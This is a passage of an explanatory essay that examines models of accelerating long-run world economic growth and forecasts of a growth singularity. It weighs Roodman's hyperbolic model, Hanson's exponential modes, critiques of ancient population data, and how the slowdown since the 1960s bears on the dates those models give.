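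Starting the series a million years ago creates a different problem. With annual data after 1950, the fitted model implies that our ancestors at that starting point had a 97.8% chance of never reaching an explosion. Of the 99 simulations Roodman ran from there, one exploded within 250,000 years and the other 98 never escaped decline.

Roodman offers two explanations. Human success may have been improbable, and we see it only because anyone who writes papers about economic history must live in a world where it happened. He thinks it more likely that the model leaves out something important. When a real population shrinks, each person has more land, so incomes recover and the decline stops. The model's equation has only one variable and doesn't include this effect.

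Roodman also doubts that the same constants can apply before and after the development of language, which he places 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Before then, a new way of making tools may have spread no faster than the descendants of its inventors. Language let people pass on any idea to anyone they met. This is a good reason to start in 10,000 BCE, although it leaves only 36 observations.

The last three rows are mainly useful as warnings. Population has almost the same B as GWP, but the recent fall in birth rates delays the date at which it is projected to reach infinity to 2175. The model fits income per person very badly, even though its date of 2028 has a standard error of only five years. When Roodman ran the income model forward from 10,000 BCE, the median path exploded by 6800 BCE.

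### Forecasts from earlier data

Roodman tested his model's forecasts of each GWP observation from 1600 to 2019, using only earlier data each time. For 1820, he fitted his equation to the data up to 1700, simulated many paths to 1820, and checked where the actual GWP fell among them.

If the model is right, the fourteen results should be scattered evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles, with no pattern from one to the next. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The chance that three given observations would all be above the 90th percentile is one in a thousand. The forecast for 1913 was too low even though the model had been fitted to data that included the rapid growth up to 1870.

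The model's forecasts for recent decades were too high. Actual output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fell in the lower part of the forecast range, because growth had been slower and steadier than the earlier history implied. The model exaggerates shocks, which widens that range, so with a more realistic level of noise these results would probably have ranked even lower.

The preferred fit to the full series has the same weakness. The percentiles pass a test of whether they are evenly spread, though Roodman notes that the test may be too weak to detect a problem with so few observations. They fail a test for independence (p = 0.007). They rise steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913 and fall steadily from 1960.

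Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. His test shows that the industrial revolution was too large to be ordinary randomness, although it looks like a small ripple on a straight line in the logarithmic plot. He also tested exponential growth, in which s is zero, and rejected it overwhelmingly. But few people believe that the economy grew at one constant average rate for 12,000 years, so this alternative was easy to reject.

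The recent errors cast more doubt on the date, because GWP would have to be growing more than twice as fast as it is today to become infinite around 2047.

### Why steady growth is unstable

A good fit alone is a weak argument for extrapolating the curve, so Roodman also asks whether economic theory gives reason to expect accelerating growth. He begins with the standard model that economists Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, in which growth settles to a constant rate.

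In a common version of that model, the economy produces output from labour, capital, human capital (people's skills) and technology. Society invests part of its output in capital and skills, which wear out over time. Technology and the labour force are exogenous: they grow at fixed rates set outside the model, so in the long run the rest of the economy also grows at a constant rate. Roodman argues that the model produces steady growth only because Solow assumed it.

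Richer societies spend more on research, and over thousands of years output also affects the number of people and how long they live. Roodman therefore lets society reinvest output in every input, including technology. Treating technology as exogenous would imply that a society's wealth has no effect on how quickly it invents things.

Roodman's essay illustrates the effect with an economy that starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles labour, capital and human capital, which is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Investment also doubles technology, which makes all the other inputs more productive, so output doubles again, to four units a year.

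Since output is now four times as large, each input grows by 4 units in the next generation instead of 1. Each input triples from 2 to 6, so output grows ninefold (3 × 3), from 4 to 36. The table continues the example for two more generations and compares it with an economy whose technology never changes.

| Generation | Units of each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
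| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 3.3 million | 16 |

With fixed technology, output doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. When society also invests in technology, output grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, 49-fold and more than 1,800-fold.

The paper makes the argument in a more general form. Each input y grows according to

dy/dt = s·A^φ·Y + δ·y

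where A is technology, Y is total output, and s, φ and δ can differ between inputs. The factor A^φ allows technology to change the effect of investment. For example, a negative φ for population represents the tendency of parents in technologically advanced societies to have fewer children and invest more in each one.

Roodman shows that, for a wide range of values, this system has no stable state with constant output and usually none with constant positive growth. The inputs either explode together at a finite date or decline together. In one simulation of a primitive economy, technology, capital and human capital all start at 0.03117, and output barely changes for centuries before exploding around the year 1800 of the simulation. If they start at 0.03107, which is 0.3% lower, the economy never takes off.

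Roodman also uses this analysis to justify modeling GWP with a single variable. As a system with several inputs approaches an explosion, each input increasingly follows its own hyperbolic equation, and all the equations share the same critical time.

A natural objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. In the equation for technology, φ measures how past progress affects the results of new research. If φ is zero, a given amount of research spending always adds the same amount of technology. If it is negative, each advance makes the next one more expensive.

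Roodman finds that constant output is unstable in his example as long as φ is above −9. American data from 1930 to 2015, first analysed by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, imply a φ of about −3 on his definitions. Total investment in research can grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research, as it has for computer chips. From his estimate of B, Roodman infers a φ of about 0.2 over the past 12,000 years, which means roughly constant returns to research.

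This answers the claim that harder research must prevent accelerating growth, but it doesn't support a date near 2047. Roodman's approximate formula linking the two constants is φ = 2B − 1/(2B). If φ is −3, B is only about 0.15, and at 2019's growth rate of 2.9%, the years-left rule would put the infinity about 230 years away. The mid-century forecast depends on research being about as productive as its long-run average, which the American data contradict.

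The lack of a good theory of steady growth doesn't make steady growth unlikely, either. The economist Charles Jones has proposed population growth as its ultimate source, but Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. He can't rule out that the steady growth of the past two centuries is a temporary departure from acceleration, but that is a long time, and it includes the period that matters most for the forecast.

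### From explosion to collapse

Roodman's model for GWP leaves out natural resources. His version with several inputs includes a fixed supply of them, which contributes to output with an exponent of 0.1. This slows growth but doesn't prevent an explosion, because the economy can keep making up for scarce resources with more of the other inputs.

Roodman then ran a variant in which the economy uses up resources. Resources start out plentiful and grow by 0.1% a year on their own, since sunlight keeps replenishing the biosphere, but each unit of output destroys 0.01 units of them.

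The change at first brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years, because resources accumulate faster than people use them while the economy is small. But once output starts to explode, the damage grows with it. Resources plunge, and output quickly falls to zero.

Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, and there are good reasons to think it is. The equations hold the damage per unit of output constant, even when resources are almost gone. Real people would respond by raising prices, switching to other materials or passing laws. The production formula also multiplies the inputs together, so output must fall to zero if any one of them does. The simulation therefore doesn't show how likely a collapse is.

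The variant has the same accelerating past but never produces infinite output. Critics who dismiss a model because infinite output is impossible therefore can't dismiss every model of accelerating growth for that reason.

### Instability, and AI as the likeliest route

Roodman agrees with Johansen and Sornette that an infinity marks the point where a model stops being accurate because something it ignored has become important. That could be natural resources or people's responses to change. He also considers the equation's use of tiny time steps, which assumes that every innovation spreads around the world at once and immediately starts to produce more. That may be close enough when growth is 1% a year, but it can't be right at 1% an hour.

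Delays would keep output finite but wouldn't prevent an enormous increase, as the example with outputs of 1, 4 and 36 shows. Physical limits on output are firmer, since the economy depends on the flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior, but the model includes no estimate of how far away those limits are.

Roodman thinks that if the long-run pattern continues, another economic explosion will come, most plausibly through AI. Machines already carry out basic operations about a million times faster than brains do, and if they could also make and carry out plans as well as people do, they would open up major new ways of producing things. He adds that an AI calculating gross world product a century from now might even include the welfare of artificial minds.

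Roodman's more general conclusion is that the human system is unstable. Growth that rises with the size of the economy magnifies disturbances, so output could soar, crash, or do one and then the other. In a revised draft a few weeks later, Roodman (2020) put this conclusion ahead of the prediction of an explosion and wrote that the model's good fit to the past suggests instability more than an inevitable rise.

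This reading is a much weaker claim than a median date of 2047. It is also harder to test, because both a boom and a collapse would support it, and Roodman gives no date by which either should have happened. The role he gives AI is his own judgement, since the model contains only total world output, which would follow the same equation whatever technology caused the growth.

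## Whether long-run growth is one accelerating curve

Johansen, Sornette and Roodman assume that one process has driven growth for thousands of years and will continue to drive it until the middle of this century. Kurzweil's date of 2045 doesn't depend on this assumption, because his computing data begin around 1900.

Supporters of a single curve think Kremer's feedback between people and ideas operates throughout the whole record. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth in Roodman's GWP series first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took 6,400 years and the next about 500. On this view, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small fluctuations around a steadily accelerating trend.

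Opponents think history consists of a few separate regimes, such as foraging, farming and industry, each with its own typical growth rate, and that growth sped up during short transitions between them. A curve drawn through two such transitions gives no reason to expect a third at any particular date.

Everyone in the dispute accepts that growth is much faster now than it was in 10,000 BCE. They disagree about what happened between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and the evidence for that period is poor.

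### Population estimates and subsistence incomes

Few countries held a modern census before the nineteenth century. The ecologist Edward Deevey estimated Stone Age populations by multiplying an assumed population density by the area of inhabited land. For 300,000 BCE, he used 0.012 people per square kilometre and 85 million square kilometres, which gives a million people. Such estimates are easy to get wrong. Roodman found that a 1984 estimate of half a million people in the early Stone Age should have been 9.65 million, based on its author's own figures for land and density.

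For population since 10,000 BCE, most economists rely on McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). According to Roodman, published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but they are not independent, because authors copied and adjusted earlier figures. The gap is wider for the first century, with McEvedy and Jones giving 170 million people in the year 1, while the United Nations series that Johansen and Sornette used starts at 300 million. HYDE, a database for climate modellers, gives an uncertainty of ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

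Economists estimate gross world product (GWP) by multiplying population by estimated income per person. Maddison estimated average income at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Roodman assumes $400 for 10,000 BCE, so income in his series rises by only about 40% over the 11,500 years to 1500, while population rises a hundredfold. The growth in his GWP series before 1500 therefore comes almost entirely from population.

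DeLong inferred ancient incomes from ancient population growth, using a relationship he found in later data. From the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. Roodman objects that people were escaping subsistence in that period, so the relationship may not apply to a time when nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. DeLong's estimates of income per person rise from $404 in the year 1 to $494 in the year 1000, while Maddison's fall slightly.

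DeLong also adjusted for improvements in quality and variety that ordinary statistics miss. He multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four but did not adjust earlier growth in this way. This makes the modern acceleration look sharper than it would if he had treated all periods alike.

### Guinnane's case against the ancient series

*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) argues that statistical results based on McEvedy and Jones's population estimates are unreliable. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones wrote that there was almost no evidence for Germany's population before the late Middle Ages, and nothing on which to base a calculation for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they gave figures for both.

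Guinnane reconstructs how they filled the gaps. They often seem to have worked backwards from a country's first census, assuming a round percentage growth rate. Where they knew nothing about a country, they borrowed the pattern of a neighbour. In their figures, for example, Afghanistan has exactly half the population of Iran in every year before 1900. For 35% of countries, they used the same growth rate between the years 1 and 1000.

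For other places, McEvedy and Jones estimated the population by judging how many people an economy of a given kind could support. They therefore assumed something similar to Kremer's mechanism, in which technology sets the size of the population, so using their figures to test that mechanism is circular.

They also chose a world total for the year 1 that was about 100 million below their total for 1000, partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought described human population. A total nearer 300 million would have meant almost no growth in the first millennium. Maddison reproduced many of their figures, revising only 23% of those for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500.

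Guinnane directs his criticism mainly at economists who compare individual countries, and some of his objections, such as those about rounding, matter less for a world total. But errors cancel in a total only when they are independent. When the estimates for many countries assume the same growth rate, an error in that rate remains in the total.

Even if the ancient population figures are very inaccurate, growth has clearly sped up overall. If population rose from a few million to a few hundred million over 10,000 years, it grew by only about 0.04% a year on average, and it has grown far faster since 1800. But the ancient figures are much too unreliable to show whether the acceleration was gradual.

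Roodman's median date barely moved when he altered the ancient data, but every version of the calculation assumed his equation, so these robustness checks don't test whether the equation is right. The ancient data matter more for that question than for estimating the date.

### Garfinkel's tests

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel asked whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. He says Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE ultimately come from one speculative paragraph, but he tested the series as it stands.

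Garfinkel estimated the scale elasticity, B, by relating the growth rate of population to its size. He started with data from 10,000 BCE and added later observations step by step. B was not significantly above zero, the value for exponential growth, until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so its upper end was just below Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for GWP.

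The observations cover very unequal periods, so Garfinkel also gave longer intervals more weight. B was then significantly above zero for most of the record, but this result depended mostly on the interval between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. When he removed that interval, the evidence for acceleration again disappeared until roughly the industrial revolution.

The growth rates in McEvedy and Jones's world totals show why.

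| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 425 to 610 | 0.18% |
| 1700–1800 | 610 to 900 | 0.39% |

Population growth averaged 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to the year 1, and 0.08% from then until 1700. Almost all the acceleration before 1500 is due to slow growth before 5000 BCE, when most people were still foragers. People who think long-run growth is one accelerating curve and people who don't both expect slow growth in that period. If the population in the year 1 was 300 million, growth halved after that year, from 0.08% to 0.04%.

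Including the industrial era makes B clearly positive, but Garfinkel argues that this doesn't settle the question. If population hadn't grown before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year, the same regression would give a B well above zero, even though the growth rate rose only once.

### Replies from Roodman and Christiano

Roodman replied that Garfinkel often tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's theory, when any B above zero is enough for a mathematical singularity. Garfinkel accepted this. The interval from −0.2 to 0.5 includes many values above zero, so the preindustrial data neither show hyperbolic growth nor rule it out.

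Roodman also objected to the example of a single jump. Fitting a smooth curve to a jump produces errors that come in runs, with several observations in a row above the curve and then several below. Kremer had checked his errors for such patterns. The objection is fair with regard to Kremer, but it also counts against Roodman's own model, whose errors fail a similar test. Roodman concedes that acceleration may have come in episodes.

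In a reply to Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to support conclusions about growth rates. He still prefers continuous acceleration with random variation, because three separate exponentials need more constants, and a model with more constants should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thinks the exponentials fit badly after 1500, when the data improve and growth rises century by century.

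Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like this, especially as new methods spread unevenly around the world. European contact with the Americas also makes the period's growth harder to interpret, because potatoes and maize let farmers in Europe and Asia use poor land, which raised population without any general increase in the rate of invention.

### Why industry might be a new regime

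Most of the economic historians Garfinkel has read treat the industrial revolution as a break with the past. One of them, Robert Allen, argues that expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines profitable, and that cheap coal made them more so. Once people had learned to use fossil fuels and to organise research, growth could sustain itself and spread to other countries.

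The location of the revolution fits this account better than Kremer's. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China had perhaps thirty times as many people and made little technical progress in the same period. China's population grew rapidly in the eighteenth century, but by one set of estimates its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and its income per person fell by about a quarter.

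Energy is another difference. Before coal, people got most of their energy from plants, by eating them, burning them or feeding them to animals. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store their energy or send it elsewhere. Fossil fuels removed a limit that a larger population could not have removed by itself.

Roodman points out that "technology" in growth models includes institutions and culture, and that more societies can try more arrangements. Christiano adds that a few centuries are a short time on a curve covering 12,000 years. If Britain industrialised in 1800 and China would have done so by 2300, chance could explain why Britain was first. This is true, but this argument makes the single curve hard to test against events within one civilisation.

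The economic historian Anton Howes, who also commented on the post, thinks any single improvement eventually stops adding to growth. Tractors, for example, raise output only until every suitable farm has one. Growth looks smooth when many such improvements overlap and stalls when they are far apart. An invention also has little effect on total output if it affects a small sector, so a great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have raised output in a mostly agricultural economy. Sudden changes in particular industries are therefore compatible with either view of how total output grew.

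### Hanson's sequence of exponential modes

The economist Robin Hanson modeled the idea of separate regimes mathematically in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He used DeLong's GWP series but replaced its oldest figures with estimates going back two million years. He assumed that each way of life grows exponentially at its own rate. A new one starts as too small a part of the economy to affect total growth, but eventually outgrows the old one.

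Hanson's simpler version adds four exponentials, which double every 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year term became the largest in 1730, and the 15-year term in 1903. The 58-year term has no obvious historical meaning, and Hanson thought it served only to make the change to industry gradual.

The version he preferred has three modes and combines them with the formula

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

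where x is the old mode's output and y the new one's. With a = 1, the formula simply adds them. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a near zero makes it very slow. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for the change to industry, which helped farming as it grew.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world output |
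|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 so far |

Hanson's formula has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. But his formula has eight constants and the hyperbola has three, so some of the improvement would occur even if the modes were not real.

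The date of 2020 for industry looks odd. Hanson suggested that the new mode might be science, since the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Under his formula, total growth when two modes are equal is the average of their rates, or about 5.5% a year in 2020. GWP grew by 2.9% in 2019. Adding the 0.7 points a year from DeLong's quality adjustment raises that to 3.6%, still well below what the model implies.

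### The next mode

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would resemble earlier ones in how much faster it grows than its predecessor and in how much the economy grows before it arrives. Hunting grew about 160 times as fast as the brains of the largest-brained animals had grown during evolution, farming about 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives the next mode a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

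The timing is much less certain. If industry multiplied output only as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when Hanson finished his calculation. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brain size did, the date is 2072. Counting only a mode's own growth while it is dominant gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. The version with four exponentials gives dates from 1963 to 2162 and doubling times from about 18 days to four years. Hanson concluded that the change would probably come within a century.

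Hanson checked the method by refitting both versions to data that ended in 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth because it predicted that industry would not become dominant until 2060, though its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed. This test shows that the method can estimate the speed of a mode that has already begun, but it doesn't show whether the method can predict one that hasn't started.

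Hanson's forecast also changed as he worked on it. In the June announcement *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), he expected growth to speed up, probably within 50 years, to a doubling time between one month and four years. His December 2000 version shortened the doubling time to days, and he wrote that the evidence for it was weak.

### How faster and faster modes reach a date

Each of Hanson's growth modes is exponential, so none reaches infinity in finite time by itself. An endless series of them would, because each mode is much shorter than the last. If every mode lasted for nine doublings and grew 150 times as fast as the one before, each would last 1/150 as long.

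| Mode | Doubling time | Length of the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 6.3 years | 57 years |
| Next | 15 days | 138 days |
| After that | 2.5 hours | 22 hours |
| After that | 1 minute | 9 minutes |

The lengths shrink so quickly that all the modes after industry, however many there are, fit into about 139 days from the start of the next mode. Each adds nine more doublings, so output reaches infinity, a mathematical singularity, by the end of that time.

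Over a long enough period, these steps approximate a hyperbola. In Hanson's table, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times with the move to farming. Output doubled another 7.6 times under farming, and the growth rate doubled 7.2 times with the move to industry. In both cases, the growth rate rose almost in proportion to output, a scale elasticity of about 0.9. Roodman therefore argues that replacing the smooth curve with episodes doesn't remove the singularity.

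If growth is a series of separate modes, the forecast depends on when the next mode starts, which is almost the same as the critical time. Hanson could estimate that date only from two or three earlier transitions. If industry is the last mode, there is no critical time. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an infinite series of modes, and he expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

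DeLong, who helped to measure this history, argues in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (DeLong, 2017) that the changes from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns the world will probably grow into. By "singularity" he means a transformation of daily life, not infinite growth. Garfinkel is more open to another jump. He thinks a forecaster who knew only that two jumps had already happened should put the probability of at least one more above 50%, though he attaches no date to that estimate.

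### Evidence that would separate the two views

The best test would be an accurate record of growth between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE. With a B of 0.55, growth should have been about five times as fast between 1000 and 1500 CE as between 5000 and 1000 BCE, because population was some twenty times larger. If farming was a single regime, the growth rate should show no clear trend. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, growth was only 1.6 times as fast, which favours separate regimes. But if the population in 1000 CE was 25% higher than they thought, the growth rate for the next five centuries would be nearly halved.

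Archaeological population estimates don't depend on McEvedy and Jones. Researchers count radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and bones, and treat the number from each period as a rough guide to population. In most of the graphs Garfinkel examined, population grows in a burst, which researchers often link to the start of intensive farming, and then levels off or falls. This looks more like a change of regime than a steady acceleration. However, Garfinkel read the results from published graphs without doing his own statistical analysis, and he gives about a one-in-three chance that the data can't distinguish the two views. Christiano doubts the data because people who change how they live also leave different remains.

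Regions that had no contact with one another could provide separate tests of the same equation. Roodman considered this but found too little data. McEvedy and Jones give only seven population estimates for the Americas before 1500, and Eurasia held so many of the world's people that its record is nearly the same as the global one.

For now, whether people see long-run growth as one accelerating curve depends largely on what they find plausible before they look at the data. Holden Karnofsky, who has used the curve in his arguments about AI, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to it in the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*.

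Future growth could be more informative. If growth follows one smooth curve, its rate should climb for several decades before anything dramatic happens. In Hanson's example of a new growth mode, by contrast, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4% of its previous level in one year and by 6% in the next, from roughly 3% to 3.2%. Within six years of that barely noticeable change, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

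## What the slowdown since the 1960s does to the forecasts

Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052 and Roodman's of 2047 both require growth rates to keep rising until those years. The growth rate of world population has fallen by more than half since the 1960s, and that of gross world product (GWP) fell and then levelled off. The slowdown doesn't affect Kurzweil's date of 2045, which depends on the price of computation.

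### Six decades of growth rates

The table shows average annual growth. The population figures are based on United Nations estimates and the GWP figures on World Bank data. The United States stands in for the richest countries. Rates in the last two columns are rounded to the nearest half a percentage point.

| Period | World population | GWP | US income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 2.0% | 5% | 3% |
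| 1970–1980 | 1.9% | 4% | 2% |
| 1980–1990 | 1.8% | 3% | 2.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 1.5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2000–2010 | 1.3% | 3% | 1% |
| 2010–2019 | 1.2% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 2019–2024 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 2% |

Johansen and Sornette say population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1970, while *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* puts the same peak in 1962. Growth had fallen to 0.83% by 2026. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

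Roodman's GWP series grows about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. This is faster than the World Bank's series because Roodman's values goods at the same prices everywhere, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries.

World population has fallen far behind hyperbolic growth since the 1960s. It reached three billion in 1960, four in 1974, five in 1987, six in 1999 and seven in 2011. It passed eight billion on 15 November 2022, according to Federico and Tena (2023). A hyperbola with B = 1 drawn through the first two dates would have reached eight billion in 1995 and infinity in 2016. Each billion since 1960 has instead taken 11 to 14 years. Population has grown by a nearly constant number of people, about 80 million a year, so its percentage growth has fallen.

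To become infinite by the forecast dates, population and output would both have to be growing much faster now. Johansen and Sornette's best population fit, which has a critical time of 2056, implies trend growth of about 4.6% in 2026. Their log-periodic waves could reduce this to about 3%, still more than three times the actual rate. A simple hyperbola with Roodman's B of 0.55 and an infinity in 2047 implies that gross world product would grow 8.7% in 2026.

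### Friction before a singularity

Johansen and Sornette expected this objection. They attribute the slowdown to friction and finite size, which round off the singularity in any real system, and they think the change of regime may already have begun. One of their examples is Euler's disk, a coin that spins on a table and speeds up as it settles. In the idealised equations it rotates infinitely many times in a finite time, but a real coin accelerates only until air drag and contact with the table stop it abruptly.

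Johansen and Sornette say that slower population growth doesn't refute the long acceleration before it, just as a spinning coin that stops may still have wobbled faster and faster beforehand. They date the peak in growth to about 80 years before the critical time. That gap is only 4% of their two-thousand-year record.

That percentage depends on where the record starts. If it starts in 1800, the same 80 years are 32% of the time to 2052. Population has also more than doubled since 1970, so the supposed rounded tip of the curve accounts for more than half of today's total.

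The argument also gives a reason to think the date it is meant to defend is too late. If population began to round off from the pure hyperbola around 1970, fitting a pure hyperbola to data that include later years will overestimate the critical time. The political scientist Taagepera (2014) makes this criticism of earlier forecasts. He thinks a mild shift away from the hyperbola began after 1900, so dates between 2005 and 2027 were already too late.

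Johansen and Sornette discarded their fit to data ending in 1970, which gave a singularity date of 2034. By their own explanation of the slowdown, that fit is more credible than the ones that gave 2052.

### Hüsler and Sornette's test

Sornette returned to the question with a colleague a decade later. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, compared two formulas for world population and for the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere:

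exponential: p = a·e^(rt) + c

power law: p = a(t_c − t)^(−1/δ) + c

They fitted both formulas to separate periods, to see whether growth was still accelerating.

| Series | Period | t_c in the power law | Better formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1850–1965 | 1988 | power law |
| Population | 1970–2008 | 3939 | no difference |
| Carbon dioxide | 1850–1954 | 2304 | no difference |
| Carbon dioxide | 1959–2009 | 2132 | no difference |
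| Carbon dioxide | 1850–2009 | 2129 | power law |

They preferred the exponential for population since 1970 because it was the simpler formula. For carbon dioxide over the whole period, the power law's squared errors were 12% smaller, but they warned that this fit combined different kinds of data, from ice cores and air samples.

They concluded that population was settling into exponential growth of about 1% a year, but their fit doesn't support this. The formula adds a fixed number of people, c, to an exponential with growth rate r. The fitted r is only 0.067% a year, so the curve is almost a straight line from 1970 to 2008, which means that population grows by a nearly constant number of people each year and its percentage growth rate falls.

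An earlier draft claimed that population growth showed no sign of slowing further. Grist, an environmental news site, asked Sornette why the draft's chart showed a falling rate, and he agreed that the wording was poorly chosen. The rate has kept falling since.

By 2014, Hüsler and Sornette had revised their findings. They now described population growth as slower than exponential since the mid-1960s and tending to level off at 1% a year. They also found that the acceleration in carbon dioxide had lasted only until 1990 and was followed by a gradual slowdown. This was a substantial concession, because in 2011 they had treated carbon dioxide as the series still heading for a singularity.

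The 2011 paper offers two explanations for the difference between the series. Population might meet physical limits sooner than emissions do, and birth rates might respond more readily to policy. Alternatively, population might still follow a hyperbola, but with a scale elasticity (B) so small that growth looks exponential for a while. The model would then still predict a singularity, but much later. With a B of 0.1 and starting from growth of 1% a year, population would become infinite in 1,000 years.

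The recent data also conflict with the theory. Hüsler and Sornette use the earlier model in which population and technology become infinite at the same moment, and they make emissions depend on both. But the data give a singularity date of 3939 for population and 2132 for carbon dioxide.

### A rounded curve with a peak in 2030

The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, expressed the idea of rounding as a formula that can be tested against population data. He plots 1/N, the inverse of population, against time, so that a hyperbola with B = 1 becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the critical time. The data from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030, but later points rise above it.

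To keep 1/N above zero, Yakovenko replaces the years left with a slightly larger quantity:

N = C/√[(t_c − t)² + τ²]

Here C sets the scale and τ is the number of years before t_c at which the rounding of the curve becomes important. Far from the critical time, τ hardly matters and the curve is a hyperbola. At the critical time, population reaches a maximum of C/τ and then declines. Yakovenko estimates τ at 32 years and suggests that the acceleration stops because the time scale of population growth can't become much shorter than a human life.

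The formula can only raise 1/N, so the straight line must pass slightly below the data. Yakovenko found that lines reaching zero in 2040 or 2050 fit reasonably well up to 2000, but no value of τ makes them fit afterwards. If his form of rounding is right, Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052 is wrong.

Yakovenko's own forecast is that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion in 2062. This already looks wrong, because the United Nations puts population at 8.30 billion in July 2026, with growth of 0.83%, more than twice the 0.38% that his formula gives. The World Bank figures he used are slightly lower, but adding three years of growth at recent rates to their 8.06 billion for 2023 gives about 8.27 billion, which is also above his peak. He writes that a delay of a decade or two wouldn't change his main findings, so the forecast is much harder to refute than its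 exact date suggests.

Other formulas smooth the curve differently. The physicist Sergei Kapitza applied the smoothing to the number of people added each year, so that population levels off instead of falling. Yakovenko objects that Kapitza's formula puts the critical time where yearly additions peak, around 2000 or 2007, while a fit to the earlier growth gives 2030. Lima's *Human Population, Power, and CO2 Dynamics* treats the past 220 years of population and carbon dioxide as S-shaped growth. With so many curves available, someone can nearly always find one that fits a slowdown after it has happened.

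No plausible population figures could contradict the rounding-off reading as Johansen and Sornette state it. A peak would count as the change of regime, renewed acceleration would count as an approach to the singularity, and level growth could count as a longer transition. To be testable, the reading would have to specify in advance how wide the rounded region is, as Yakovenko's version does.

### A pause in the acceleration

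Roodman instead suggests that steady growth in the industrial era could be a "temporary, century-scale deviation" from acceleration, but also allows that growth may be slowing for good.

His best argument is that growth theory explains acceleration more easily than constancy. He quotes Robert Solow's warning that the steady state "may be a dangerous place" for growth theory to end. There is also a precedent in Maddison's figures, where income per person fell slightly between the years 1 and 1000, yet growth later rose far above its earlier rate. Someone in the year 1000 who extrapolated from the previous millennium would have missed the later acceleration.

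Under the years-left rule, a constant growth rate gives the same number of years left, so the critical time moves a year later every year. At the 2.9% growth of 2019 and a B of 0.55, the infinity is 63 years away, in about 2082. Roodman's median is earlier, at 2047, because his equation calculates future growth from the size of the economy, not its recent growth rate.

Tom Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, considers this a serious weakness. In the fitted model, the growth rate doubles each time GWP grows about 3.5-fold. Output in 2019 was far above its twentieth-century average, so the model predicted growth far above average too. Its median growth forecast for 2020 was 7%, even though the data it was fitted to included 2019. The richest economies were growing by about 2% a year at the time.

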